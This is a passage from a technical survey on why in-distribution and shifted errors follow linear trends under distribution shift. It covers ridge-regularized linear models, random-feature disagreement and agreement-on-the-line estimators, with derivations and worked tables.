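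That is doubtful for the grayscale images. Converting a photograph to grayscale makes the three color values of each pixel equal, which removes all variance along directions that represent differences in color and leaves the variation in brightness roughly unchanged. In the theory, a direction without variance contributes nothing to the label, so having learned it poorly does not hurt a model. Applied literally to pixels, the ReLU formula gives a slope of about 1 or less, unless someone rescales the images to restore the lost variance.

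A grayscale photograph of a goldfish keeps the label "goldfish" but loses the orange that helped identify the fish. Converting images to grayscale therefore destroys information about the label, which none of the covariate shifts in the theory do. The measured slope of 1.37 may reflect this loss rather than variance moving toward poorly learned directions.

The slope also depends on the choice of axes. The ImageNet plot shows accuracy in percent. On such axes, Recht and colleagues fit a slope of 1.11 for ImageNetV2, while Baek and colleagues fit a slope of 0.946 on probit axes. The slope for the same shift can therefore be above or below 1, and the theorem does not determine which value to compare with a slope for squared error.

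The theorem also differs from the ImageNet plot in what varies and what is measured. It considers one family of networks that vary only in width, and it measures the squared error of a real-valued prediction. The ImageNet plot contains classifiers with many different architectures and training methods. The slopes in the activation-function table suggest that even random-feature models would scatter if a plot mixed several kinds. Tripuraneni and colleagues list other loss functions, such as logistic loss, as future work.

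Random-feature models reproduce both the linear trend and the benefit of greater width. From this they conclude, without relying on the ImageNet slopes, that neither is likely to be specific to deep learning and that both may follow from high dimensionality. The proposition shows that a linear trend can arise without learned features, but not that the trends among deep networks have the same cause. The effect of training set size is a reason to doubt that they do.

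Lee and colleagues ran a test closer to the theory's setting. They trained random-feature models on CIFAR-10 and compared their errors on the original test images and on foggy ones with the theoretical line. The models and the loss matched the theory, but the inputs were not Gaussian and the target was not linear. They describe their experiments as generally consistent with the theory, including those on Camelyon17, where Miller and colleagues had found no clear accuracy trend across a set of models that included random-feature models. The squared errors of one model family can therefore follow a line even when accuracies across many models are widely scattered.

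## 2022 to 2024: One curve for all ridge-regularized linear models

Proposition 5.6 gives a line for networks that differ only in width. In *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022) drop the random layer and let the training loss, the kind of labels, the label noise, the number of examples and the strength of the ridge penalty all vary at once. They ask when all the resulting linear models lie on a single curve. The journal version, LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2024), contains the same theorems.

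Their shifts are covariate shifts, so the vector of true weights b stays fixed.

### Regression when the inputs lie in a subspace

In the simplest setting, the training inputs lie in a subspace and have variance 1 in every direction within it. The shifted inputs lie in a different subspace. The label is b·x plus noise, and ridge regression fits the weights with unlimited data.

1. Let b_in be the part of b inside the training subspace and b_out the part outside it. The training data contains no information about b_out, so the ridge penalty sets those weights to zero. The fitted weights are s·b_in, where s is 1/(1 + penalty constant).
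2. The ID error is (1 − s)²‖b_in‖² plus the noise variance.
3. The fitted weights differ from the true ones by (1 − s)b_in + b_out. If Σ* is the covariance matrix of the shifted inputs, the shifted error is

   (1 − s)² b_inᵀΣ*b_in + 2(1 − s) b_inᵀΣ*b_out + a constant.

4. Only s changes with the penalty. The first term changes in proportion to the ID error, but the middle term contains 1 − s without the square. The two errors therefore lie on a line exactly when b_inᵀΣ*b_out = 0.

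Theorem 1 of LeJeune and colleagues lists three situations that meet this condition. In the first, one of the two subspaces contains the other. In the second, b lies within the training subspace. In the third, the true weights are random and uncorrelated with equal variances, so the middle term averages to zero and the line holds for the average errors.

A two-dimensional example shows how badly the relation can fail otherwise. Suppose the training inputs vary only along the first coordinate, the shifted inputs vary only along the diagonal (1, 1), and the true weights are b = (1, −1). Without label noise, the ID error is (1 − s)² and the shifted error is s²/2, where s is the learned first weight. Weakening the penalty raises s from 0 to 1, which lowers the ID error from 1 to 0 and raises the shifted error from 0 to 0.5. The shifted error rises because the two true weights cancel on the diagonal,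 so learning only one of them gives a larger error than learning neither.

### Object detectors on COCO and VOC

LeJeune and colleagues tested whether squared error also follows a line in practice, using 13 object detectors trained on COCO 2017, a large dataset of annotated photographs. The detectors came from six families, including Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5. The researchers measured the mean squared error of the predicted box coordinates around people, on COCO validation images and on the older VOC 2012 dataset. The COCO errors were roughly between 0.01 and 0.015. Every detector had a higher error on VOC, and the errors on the two datasets were approximately linearly related.

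They then examined the 512 features that feed the last layer of YOLOv5. The 100 strongest principal directions accounted for 96.0% of the variance on COCO and 95.6% on VOC, which supports treating the features as lying near a subspace. The COCO and VOC subspaces had a similarity of 0.855, where 1 means they coincide. Two random 100-dimensional subspaces would score about 0.44.

The subspaces clearly overlap, but neither contains the other. Squaring 0.855 gives 0.73, so on average about a quarter of a direction in one subspace lies outside the other. Theorem 1 also assumes one set of features and a varying ridge penalty, but each of the 13 detectors computes its own features. The experiment establishes a linear trend for a regression error but only loosely supports the explanation.

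### Removing noise from signals

Linear trends also occur in image reconstruction, and LeJeune and colleagues analyze a simple version of it. A signal x lies in a subspace, a device records x plus noise of variance σ², and a ridge-penalized linear estimator tries to recover x. After the shift, the signal lies in another subspace. If the two subspaces have the same dimension and the noise stays the same, their Theorem 4 becomes

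shifted error = a × ID error + (1 − a)(1 + s²σ²),

where a is the average squared cosine of the angles between the subspaces and s is now 1/(1 + σ² + penalty constant). The term s²σ² changes with the penalty, so the relation is not exactly linear. With σ² = 0.01 this term never exceeds 0.01, and the plotted relation is almost straight. With σ² = 1 it can reach 0.25, and the relation bends strongly. Theorem 5 extends the result, with a small error, to devices that record fewer random measurements than the signal has coordinates.

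### Every fitted vector is the true vector plus noise

With limited data, the fitted weights also contain noise. The main results of LeJeune and colleagues are for mean-zero Gaussian inputs in the proportional limit. The training labels may be any function of b·x and independent random noise, so they can be real-valued or binary. Training minimizes a convex loss plus a ridge penalty.

A symmetry argument shows what all the fitted vectors have in common. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2020) gives it for logistic regression without a penalty. The argument starts with the case where the inputs have equal variance in every direction.

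1. Rotate all training inputs around the axis b. This leaves b·x unchanged for every example, so the labels stay the same. Because the input distribution is round, the rotated dataset is as likely as the original one.
2. The loss depends on the weights θ only through the products θ·x, and the ridge penalty depends only on the length of θ. Training on the rotated data therefore gives the rotated weights.
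3. The part of θ perpendicular to b is thus equally likely to point in any perpendicular direction.

The fitted vector is therefore p times the true vector plus a part in a random direction. In high dimension, this second part behaves like q times a vector of independent standard normal noise:

θ ≈ p·b + q·(noise).

The numbers p and q depend on the loss, the labels, the sample size and the penalty. In the proportional limit, they no longer vary from one training set to the next. LeJeune and colleagues take this from a theorem in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021). If the training inputs fill only a subspace, the same formula holds within that subspace, and the weights outside it are zero.

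Zhao and colleagues show that p is greater than 1 in unpenalized logistic regression, so the fitted weights systematically exaggerate the true effects. This does not affect classification accuracy, which depends only on the direction of θ.

### From the angle to the classification error

In this model, the correct class is the sign of b·x, and the classifier predicts the sign of θ·x. Label noise can corrupt the training data, but it does not count toward the error. In contrast, the two Gaussian classes in Miller and colleagues' model overlap, so even the best classifier makes mistakes.

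The quantities b·x and θ·x are jointly normal with mean zero. If their correlation is ρ, they have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. Their signs behave like those of the projections of a random point onto two directions separated by the angle arccos(ρ), where the point is drawn from a round cloud centered at the origin of a plane. The projections have opposite signs if the point lies in either of two opposite wedges, each with angle arccos(ρ). Together, the wedges cover a share arccos(ρ)/π of the plane.

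Measure the weights in units that make the average squared true weight 1. On the training distribution, the correlation is then p/√(p² + q²), which gives

tan(π × ID error) = q/p.

LeJeune and colleagues describe the shift by three numbers, which they call γ, κ and μ. Since γ already denotes the noise factor of a scale shift, they become g, k and u here:

- g is the factor by which the shift multiplies the variance of the learnable signal b_in·x.
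- k is the factor by which it multiplies the average input variance inside the training subspace, and so the variance that the noise in θ adds to the predictions.
- u is the variance of the whole signal b·x after the shift, divided by the variance of its learnable part. It is at least 1, and it exceeds 1 if the shifted inputs vary along directions that matter for the label but were absent from the training data. It has nothing to do with the missed share u of the random-feature formulas.

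After the shift, the signal has variance proportional to ug, the predictions have variance proportional to p²g + q²k, and their covariance is proportional to pg. The squared correlation is therefore

1 / ( u · (1 + (k/g)(q/p)²) ).

Replacing q/p with tan(π × ID error) and applying the wedge formula again gives the classification part of their Theorem 3:

1/cos²(π × shifted error) = u · (1 + (k/g) · tan²(π × ID error)).

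Neither p nor q remains. If u = 1, the relation simplifies to

tan(π × shifted error) = √(k/g) · tan(π × ID error).

Taking logarithms turns the factor √(k/g) into a constant offset, so the models lie on a line of slope 1 when the axes show the logarithm of the tangent.

Suppose u = 1 and k/g = 5. An ID error of 10% corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, whose tangent is 0.325. Multiplying by √5 gives 0.727, the tangent of 36 degrees, so the shifted error is 20%. An ID error of 5% becomes 10.8%. The table compares this shift with one that changes only u.

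| ID error | Shifted error, u = 1 and k/g = 5 | Shifted error, u = 1.2 and k/g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 13.4% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 13.4% |
| 5% | 10.8% | 14.2% |
| 10% | 20.0% | 16.5% |
| 20% | 32.4% | 23.6% |
| 40% | 45.4% | 40.9% |

New directions keep the shifted error above a nonzero minimum, however much training data is used. With a larger k/g, the shifted error can still approach zero, because small errors are multiplied by nearly the same factor, here √5 or about 2.2. A larger k/g does not change the error of a classifier that is already at chance.

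LeJeune and colleagues also prove a converse to the theorem. A monotonic relation that depends only on b and the two distributions exists if and only if g, u and k settle to fixed values in high dimension, and it must then have the form above.

Changing the sample size or the penalty moves a model along the curve, as in Miller and colleagues' experiments. Proposition 5.6 did not reproduce the sample-size result.

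### Task-dependent shifts

LeJeune and colleagues call a shift task-dependent when g and k differ, because it changes the input variance differently along directions with large and small true weights. The noise in θ is equally large in every direction of the training subspace, so a model learns large weights with less relative error. A shift toward directions with large weights therefore makes g larger than k and the task easier, while a shift toward directions with small weights makes the task harder.

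A ratio of 5 requires a drastic shift. For example, suppose the true weights in half of the directions are three times as large as in the other half. If the squared weights are scaled to average 1, they are 1.8 and 0.2. To reach k/g = 5, the shift has to remove all variance from the directions with large weights, which leaves only 0.2 units of signal variance for each unit of input variance.

If the true weights are random and the shift does not depend on them, g equals k. If u = 1 as well, the shift does not change the classification error. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume such random weights, so all their shifts are task-independent.

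### Why regression needs g = k

Squared error depends on the length of θ as well as its direction. If f is the share of the d dimensions that the training subspace covers, then

ID error = f · [(1 − p)² + q²]

shifted error = f · [g(1 − p)² + kq² + g(u − 1)].

The shift multiplies the error from shrinking the signal by g and the error from noise by k. When g = k, the second formula reduces to

shifted error = g × ID error + g·f·(u − 1),

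which is the regression part of Theorem 3. When g and k differ, two models with equal ID error can have very different shifted errors. The table shows this for g = 1, k = 5, u = 1 and f = 1.

| Model | ID squared error | Shifted squared error | ID classification error | Shifted classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly shrunk: p = 0.7, q = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 4.5% | 9.8% |
| Noisy: p = 0.9, q = 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 10.2% | 20.4% |

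No single curve can contain both pairs of squared errors, but the classification errors of the same models lie on one curve because they depend only on q/p. The converse is therefore stricter for regression, where a monotonic relation exists if and only if g, u and k have limits and g = k. When g and k differ, varying the penalty of one model still traces a curve, but models trained with other losses or sample sizes can trace different ones.

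LeJeune and colleagues checked both parts in simulations with 1,000 training examples and 800 coordinates. For regression, g was about 1.56, u about 1.14 and f was 0.9, so the predicted line was 0.20 + 1.56 × ID error. The simulated models stayed close to it as the penalty varied. For classification, they set k = 5g and compared ridge and logistic regression on labels that were wrong 20% of the time, and ridge regression on exact real-valued labels. All three approximately followed the same predicted curve. Individual runs showed small reversals, which should disappear in the limit.

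Work on choosing the ridge penalty leads to the same distinction between task-independent and task-dependent shifts. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) prove that when the true weights are random with equal variances, the penalty that minimizes the in-distribution squared error also minimizes the shifted error, for every covariate shift. A monotonic relation between the two errors implies this result, because errors that rise and fall together reach their minimum at the same model.

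The agreement ends when the shift depends on the true weights. With equal training variances, more coordinates than examples and no label noise, Patil and colleagues find that the best penalty for the shifted data is negative when a condition equivalent to g > k holds. Under such a shift, shrinkage increases error more than noise does, and a negative penalty undoes some of the shrinkage caused by the lack of data.

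They saw a similar pattern on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a model that predicts the digit's numerical value. The best penalty was 1.03 on the full test distribution. It fell to 0.48, 0.00 and −0.48 as they removed the fours, then the threes and then the twos from the test data.

### The log-tangent axis and the probit axis

LeJeune and colleagues call the log-tangent transform strikingly similar to the probit transform of Miller and colleagues. They show that if t is the log-tangent value of an error, the error is within 0.01 of ½Φ(t/√2). So t is close to √2 times the probit of twice the error, whereas the usual plots show the probit of the accuracy itself. The two transforms differ most near chance, where the probit of the accuracy is 0 and the log-tangent value is infinite.

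The bound is also loose for accurate models. An error of 1% has a log-tangent of −3.46, but the approximation gives 0.36% for that value. For small errors, the log-tangent is nearly the logarithm of the error plus a constant, so it is more like the logit than the probit.

On ordinary probit axes, the relation with u = 1 and k/g = 5 is therefore a curve through the origin. Its slope is 0.45 near chance and rises above 1 at high accuracy. Between 80% and 95% ID accuracy, the curve is nearly straight, staying within about one percentage point of a line with slope 0.97 and intercept −0.37.

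Two Gaussian classes under a scale shift cannot produce this pattern, because their line has slope α/γ and no intercept. The seven CIFAR-10 models that Recht and colleagues highlighted show it, with a nearly constant drop of 0.42 to 0.47 probit units. Over the same range of ID accuracy, the log-tangent relation with k/g = 5 gives similar drops of 0.34 to 0.44. This similarity does not test the theory, because the value 5 is only an illustration and CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

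Such formulas are hard to tell apart on a scatter plot. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra fitted ImageNet accuracies with two connected line segments on untransformed axes. The R² was 0.997, within 0.0004 of the R² for a straight line on probit axes. Even a single straight line on untransformed axes reached 0.988.

Based on the resemblance to the probit line, LeJeune and colleagues suggest that a newly collected copy of a dataset may only rescale existing directions in a task-dependent way, without adding new ones. The shape of the trend is weak evidence for this, since other formulas fit equally well. Measuring g, k and u on a network's features would test this idea directly.

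### Handwritten digits from MNIST to ARDIS

LeJeune and colleagues applied the classification relation to deep networks that distinguish even from odd digits. They trained seven networks on MNIST and tested them on ARDIS, which contains digits from historical Swedish church records. They recorded each network when its validation accuracy first reached 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and again after 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They repeated the training eight times per network, then chose u and k/g separately for each network to fit its results.

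LeJeune and colleagues report that the fitted curves describe six of the networks well, but not ResNet50. Several networks lost accuracy on ARDIS when they reached about 90% on MNIST, and ResNet50 lost the most. The theoretical curve always rises, so no choice of u and k/g can reproduce such a dip. The researchers suspect that the networks' features changed during training, whereas the theory assumes fixed features.

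Even the good fits are a weak test, since each curve has two adjustable parameters and about six points. LeJeune and colleagues expected k/g to exceed 1 because the shift goes from an easy task to a harder one. They suggest that the shift might be task-dependent because slanted and embellished digits are more common in ARDIS and might enlarge the corresponding features. They did not measure whether those features were larger.

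The networks also followed different curves. The theory allows this because each network has its own features, but it does not explain why more than a thousand varied CIFAR-10 models fell on one line.

### Other test losses and other penalties

Theorem 3 covers almost any convex training loss but only two measures of test performance, squared error and classification error. LeJeune and colleagues show by simulation that the relation can fail when test performance is measured by logistic or hinge loss, two common training losses that penalize confident mistakes more heavily. They used a task-independent shift with u = 1.2 and varied only the amount of true signal in the weights. In-distribution and shifted classification errors rose and fell together, but in-distribution and shifted logistic losses did not, and neither did the hinge losses.

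This is because these losses depend on the length of the weight vector. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of the ID examples and 85% of the shifted ones, and all its scores are +2 or −2. Its average logistic loss is 0.15 in distribution and 0.43 after the shift. Doubling the weights changes none of its answers, but it lowers the ID loss to 0.06 and raises the shifted loss to 0.62, because greater confidence reduces the average loss only when mistakes are rare. LeJeune and colleagues therefore advise developers to compare classifiers by validation error instead of validation loss.

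The counterexample shows that losses are not guaranteed to follow a regular trend, but it changes the weights in ways that ordinary training may not, so losses can still follow one among the models people train. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found such trends for language models, whose usual loss is the multiclass form of logistic loss.

The ridge penalty matters because it treats all directions alike. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights sets small weights to exactly zero, so the fitted vector no longer has the form p·b + q·(noise) in each coordinate, though averages over the whole training subspace still behave as if it did. For such penalties, LeJeune and colleagues recover the relation when g = k, but they do not expect it to hold in general when a task-dependent shift weights some coordinates more than others.

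### How much depends on Gaussian inputs and equal variances

The arccosine formula requires b·x and θ·x to be jointly normal. In support of this assumption, Loureiro and colleagues report that a Gaussian model reproduces the learning curves of many realistic datasets, including curves for classifiers trained on neural-network features. But *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) describes data for which Gaussian predictions fail. In this data, a few hidden factors carry the class information, and unless these factors are themselves Gaussian, the classifier's score is not normal even in high dimension.

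The more restrictive assumption is that the training inputs have equal variance in every direction of their subspace. LeJeune and colleagues write that their simplifying assumptions come "at little expense of generality", and their Theorems 13 and 15 do cover unequal variances, but under much stricter conditions. When the variances are unequal, the fitted weights depend on a third number, c, and the signal along a direction with training eigenvalue ℓ is multiplied by ℓ/(ℓ + c). The theorems' conditions must hold for every positive c.

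For regression, this allows few shifts that keep the principal directions. The factors ℓ/(ℓ + c) for different eigenvalues change differently with c, so a mismatch in the directions that share one eigenvalue cannot cancel a mismatch in the directions that share another. The overlap r, averaged over the directions that share an eigenvalue ℓ, must therefore equal ℓ times a constant that is the same for all eigenvalues. If all eigenvalues differ, the shift must multiply every training variance by the same factor.

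Classification has a similar problem. In this example, the training variance is 4 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half, the true weights are equal in size, and the shift swaps the two variances. The first model below has a very strong ridge penalty and unlimited clean data, so it shrinks the weights of the low-variance directions most. The second uses ordinary least squares on limited, noisy data.

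| Model | ID error | Shifted error |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong ridge penalty, no noise | 10.8% | 20.5% |
| Least squares with noisy weights | 10.8% | 15.1% |

If the training variances were equal, two models with the same ID error would have the same shifted error. Here, their shifted errors differ by more than five percentage points, even though both models are linear and use the same features.

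The YOLOv5 features do not meet the assumption of equal variances either. Their variance falls quickly from one principal direction to the next, even among the leading directions. This decay makes a subspace a reasonable approximation, but it also makes the variances inside the subspace far from equal.

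## 2023 to 2025: Reading the slope from agreement between models

Fitting a line to in-distribution and shifted accuracy takes labeled examples from the shifted distribution. These are often expensive, but unlabeled examples, such as slides from a new hospital, are usually easy to collect. In 2022, Baek and colleagues found that unlabeled examples can be enough to estimate the line, because the rate at which pairs of networks agree follows nearly the same line as their accuracy. Researchers later proposed two theories to explain this, one using random-feature regression and the other using two Gaussian classes.

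### Agreement follows the accuracy line

The agreement of two classifiers is the share of inputs on which they predict the same class, so it can be computed without knowing the correct class. Baek and colleagues plotted shifted agreement against ID agreement for pairs of networks, with both on the probit scale. On six of the eight shifts they examined most closely, accuracy and agreement each followed a line with an R² of at least 0.97. The table compares the two lines, and its last two columns show the shifted accuracy predicted from each line for a model with 80% ID accuracy.

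| Shifted test set | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | Prediction of accuracy line | Prediction of agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 68.9% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | 68.2% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | 63.8% | 64.8% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 68.7% | 70.7% |
| Satellite images | 0.952 | 0.954 | 73.8% | 75.2% |

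The predictions differ by two percentage points or less, except on CIFAR-10.2. CIFAR-10.2 is also the only one of the six shifts where Baek and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the slopes. On all six shifts, the agreement line gives the more optimistic prediction.

On the other two shifts, both trends were weak. The R² was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement on the Camelyon17 tumor images, and 0.74 and 0.42 on wildlife photographs. Baek and colleagues therefore proposed that if the agreement points lie on a line, a developer may assume that the accuracies do too.

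The simpler estimator, ALine-S, fits a line to the agreement points and applies it to each model's ID accuracy. ALine-D also uses the residuals. It assumes that when a pair's agreement lies above the line, the average of the two models' accuracies lies above it by the same amount on the probit scale. Each pair gives one equation, and with three or more models, least squares gives an estimate for each model. ALine-D's average error was 3.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10.2 and at most 2.1 on the other five shifts in the table. It was about 5 points on the tumor and wildlife images, which fail the reliability check.

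Kim and colleagues found larger errors for networks without a clear trend, more than 10 points on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise and about 13 on Camelyon17. Test-time adaptation restored the accuracy trend, and the errors fell to as little as 2.3 and 1.4 points, respectively.

It is not obvious why agreement behaves this way. A model's agreement with a perfect classifier equals its accuracy, but Baek and colleagues found that pairs of poor networks follow the line too. They also tested other models on CIFAR-10 with fog, including linear classifiers, nearest neighbors, random forests and random features. These models' accuracies lay on the same line as the networks' accuracies, but their agreement followed lines with different slopes or intercepts. Baek and colleagues concluded that the match between the accuracy and agreement lines was specific to neural networks.

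### Three kinds of disagreement in random-feature regression

Lee and colleagues (2023) study the random-feature model of Tripuraneni and colleagues, with the same Gaussian inputs, linear target and proportional limit. Since the outputs are real numbers, they measure disagreement by the mean squared difference between two models' predictions. They distinguish three kinds:

- Independent disagreement compares models with different random first layers and different training sets.
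- Shared-sample disagreement compares models with different first layers and the same training set.
- Shared-weight disagreement compares models with the same first layer and different training sets.

Independent disagreement is exactly twice the variance in the formula for the error. Let f₁ and f₂ be two models' predictions for an input, and let m be the average prediction over all training sets and first layers. Then

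(f₁ − f₂)² = (f₁ − m)² + (f₂ − m)² − 2(f₁ − m)(f₂ − m).

The first two terms each average to the variance. The last term averages to zero because the models have no randomness in common. Since the error is the bias plus the variance,

error = bias + ½ × independent disagreement.

Comparing models with each other cannot reveal the bias, because it comes from mistakes that they share.

### Why the slopes match and the intercepts differ

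For ridgeless networks with more features than examples, the width enters the variance only through t = n/(N − n). With equal scales before and after the shift, and in the notation of the ridgeless error formulas,

shared-sample disagreement = 2t · F₂ · (ω + avg[ru])

independent disagreement = shared-sample disagreement + 2F₁ · avg[ru(1 − u)].

The additional term in the second formula is twice the variance that comes from the choice of training set alone. It does not depend on the width, and neither does the bias. When the width changes, the error and both kinds of disagreement therefore change only through t, and all three have the same slope,

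(ω + avg[ru]) / (ω + avg[ℓu]).

This is the exact linear relation in Theorem 4.1 of Lee and colleagues. The intercepts differ because they come from the terms without t. Shared-sample disagreement has no such term, so its line passes through the origin. The intercept for independent disagreement comes from the training-set variance, and the one for the error comes from half that variance plus the bias.

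The earlier example with training variances of 3 and 1/3 shows how much this matters. Each table entry gives the ID value, then the value after the hard shift.

| Width N/n | Error | Independent disagreement | Shared-sample disagreement | Shared-weight disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.805, 1.270 | 1.501, 2.181 | 1.464, 2.110 | 1.322, 1.948 |
| 2 | 0.256, 0.479 | 0.403, 0.599 | 0.366, 0.527 | 0.299, 0.464 |
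| 5 | 0.119, 0.281 | 0.128, 0.203 | 0.092, 0.132 | 0.090, 0.153 |
| Infinite | 0.073, 0.215 | 0.037, 0.071 | 0, 0 | 0.037, 0.071 |

The error, independent disagreement and shared-sample disagreement all have a slope of 1.44. Their intercepts are 0.110, 0.018 and 0, respectively. The bias contributes 0.101 of the error's intercept.

A developer who estimates the line from shared-sample disagreement and applies it to the ID error underestimates the shifted error. For the network with twice as many features as examples, the predicted shifted error is 1.44 × 0.256 = 0.369, but the true value is 0.479. For the infinitely wide network, the prediction is 0.105, about half of the true 0.215. The line does give the correct change in shifted error between two widths. The agreement lines of the image benchmarks also underestimate shifted error, but by much less.

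For shared-weight disagreement, the shifted values are not an exact linear function of the ID values. Giving both models the same first layer removes the variance that comes from that layer alone, which depends on the width through ψq/(1 − ψq) instead of t. The curvature is slight in the example, where the slope is 1.45 between the two narrowest networks in the table and 1.54 between the two widest.

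With fewer features than examples, the missed shares u change with the width, and Lee and colleagues find no linear relation for any of the three kinds of disagreement. With a small ridge penalty, the linear relations for independent and shared-sample disagreement still approximately hold.

### Tests on CIFAR-10-C, Tiny ImageNet-C and Camelyon17

Lee and colleagues trained ReLU random-feature models on 1,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 3,000 to 49,000 features and no ridge penalty. They used two classes from CIFAR-10 and two groups of ten classes from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The shifted images for these two datasets were artificially corrupted versions from CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C. They also trained on Camelyon17 slides from one hospital and tested on slides from another.

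The slope was calculated from the formula, using the two covariance matrices estimated from test images, rather than fitted. Neither method requires labels. Shared-sample disagreement followed a line on all three datasets, although none of them meets the theory's assumptions.

The squared errors showed no clear linear trend on Tiny ImageNet or Camelyon17, even though Lee and colleagues fitted the intercept of the error line to the data. The Camelyon17 result therefore supports a linear trend for disagreement but not for error.

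Lee and colleagues attribute the missing trend to a change in the relation between images and labels, which disagreement between models cannot measure. In their model, however, such a change would not remove the line. The average prediction is the same at every width, so new labels would add the same amount to every network's shifted error, moving the intercept but not changing the slope. Some other departure from the theory must contribute, such as a bias that changes with width on real images.

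### Agreement as a bivariate normal probability

In 2025, Baek and colleagues returned to classification with the two Gaussian classes of Miller and colleagues. Here agreement has an exact formula.

1. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two linear classifiers with ID probit values z₁ and z₂. For an example with label y, the scores y(θ₁·x) and y(θ₂·x) are jointly normal. Dividing each score by its standard deviation gives variables with means z₁ and z₂ and variance 1.
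2. The correlation between the two scores is c = θ₁ᵀΣθ₂ / √(θ₁ᵀΣθ₁ · θ₂ᵀΣθ₂). Baek and colleagues call it the similarity score.
3. The classifiers agree when both are right, so that both scores are positive, or when both are wrong, so that both are negative.

Let Φ₂(p, q; c) be the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation c fall below p and q respectively. Then

agreement = Φ₂(z₁, z₂; c) + Φ₂(−z₁, −z₂; c).

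A scale shift multiplies z₁ and z₂ by the slope α/γ and leaves c unchanged. The accuracy line passes through the origin, and agreement follows it only if c has a suitable value.

Two classifiers with chance accuracy show why. Their probit accuracies are 0 before and after the shift, so the shift doesn't change their agreement, which is 1 − arccos(c)/π by the wedge argument for correlated signs. If c = 0.5, they agree on 66.7% of inputs under both distributions, and their point lies on the diagonal. For the point to lie on a line with slope 0.5 on probit axes, shifted agreement would have to be 58.5%. The point is on that line only if c = 0, when the classifiers agree on half of the inputs.

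For better classifiers, agreement stays close to the accuracy line only when the two models are moderately similar. For two classifiers with 84.1% ID accuracy and a slope of 0.8, the formula puts agreement within 0.05 probit units of the line when c is between about 0.10 and 0.59. A larger shift, with a slope of 0.5, narrows that range to between about 0.17 and 0.37.

### Mixtures of the optimal classifier and a random vector

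The similarity of two classifiers depends on how they came about. Baek and colleagues represent a partly trained classifier as a mixture,

θ = aθ⋆ + √(1 − a²) · ε,

where θ⋆ is the optimal classifier for the ID data, scaled to length 1, ε is a random unit vector perpendicular to it, and a lies between 0 and 1. Training starts at a random vector (a = 0) and moves toward the optimal classifier (a = 1). Real training does not follow this straight path, but in simulations the similarity scores of logistic classifiers trained by gradient descent had the same distribution as those of the mixtures.

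If the classes are spherical, mixing in a random vector reduces the ID probit value from z⋆, the value of the optimal classifier, to az⋆. The similarity of two mixtures is

c = a₁a₂ + √(1 − a₁²) · √(1 − a₂²) · (ε₁·ε₂).

In high dimension, ε₁ and ε₂ are nearly perpendicular, so c is close to a₁a₂ = z₁z₂/z⋆². Two classifiers of a given accuracy are therefore less similar when the optimal classifier is more accurate. The table shows the result for two classifiers with 84.1% ID accuracy.

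| ID accuracy of optimal classifier | Similarity c | ID agreement | Shifted agreement, slope 0.8 (on the line) | Shifted agreement, slope 0.5 (on the line) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.5% | 0.69 | 84.9% | 81.8% (79.6%) | 77.6% (69.7%) |
| 93.3% | 0.44 | 79.8% | 75.3% (74.7%) | 69.3% (66.1%) |
| 97.7% | 0.25 | 76.6% | 71.2% (71.9%) | 63.8% (64.2%) |
| 99.9% | 0.11 | 74.7% | 68.5% (70.2%) | 60.1% (63.0%) |

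If the best possible accuracy is 88.5%, two classifiers with 84.1% accuracy are both close to optimal and share most of the optimal classifier's mistakes. They still agree after the shift, although their accuracy has fallen, so a developer who used their agreement to estimate accuracy would overestimate it. The bias in random-feature regression also consists of shared mistakes and has the same effect.

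Under Proposition 4.2 of Baek and colleagues, the optimal classifier should have an accuracy of 98.6% for a slope of 0.8 and 99.5% for a slope of 0.5. These values come from a polynomial they fitted by hand over a range of accuracies. For the pair in the table, the exact formula gives lower values, about 95% and 97%. An even more accurate optimal classifier moves agreement slightly below the line, so higher accuracy is not always better.

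The third condition concerns the covariance. With 500 dimensions and equal variances, the product ε₁·ε₂ is typically about 0.045 in size, so pairs of models with the same accuracies have nearly the same similarity. With unequal variances, the high-variance directions dominate the similarity score. Baek and colleagues simulated eigenvalues that fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The similarity of two random vectors then varies roughly as much as it would with equal variances in only 2.5 dimensions, where its typical size is about 0.6. Pairs with the same accuracies therefore differ widely in agreement, so the agreement points scatter even though the accuracies stay exactly on their line.

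In the simulations with 500 equal variances, agreement followed the accuracy line for slopes from 0.4 to 0.9 but not for a slope of 0.2. With the fast-decaying eigenvalues, many pairs also deviated from the line at moderate slopes.

This theory shows that the lines can match without a neural network. It also suggests why the linear models in the 2022 experiments failed to match. Logistic and ridge regression each have a single best solution for a given training set and penalty, so models trained close to it depend little on their random starting point and make similar mistakes. The theory does not explain why the intercepts match, because both lines pass through the origin in the Gaussian model but not in the benchmarks.

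### Linear classifiers on CLIP features

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) directly tests the role of similarity using linear classifiers on fixed CLIP features. The classifiers differed in their random starting weights, the order of the training data or the random tenth of the data used for training. Accuracy and agreement followed matching lines only when the starting weights differed. In the other two cases, the agreement line lay much closer to the diagonal. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ALine-D's average error relative to the true accuracy was 14.6% with different starting weights, 37.0% with different data orders and 35.9% with different subsets.

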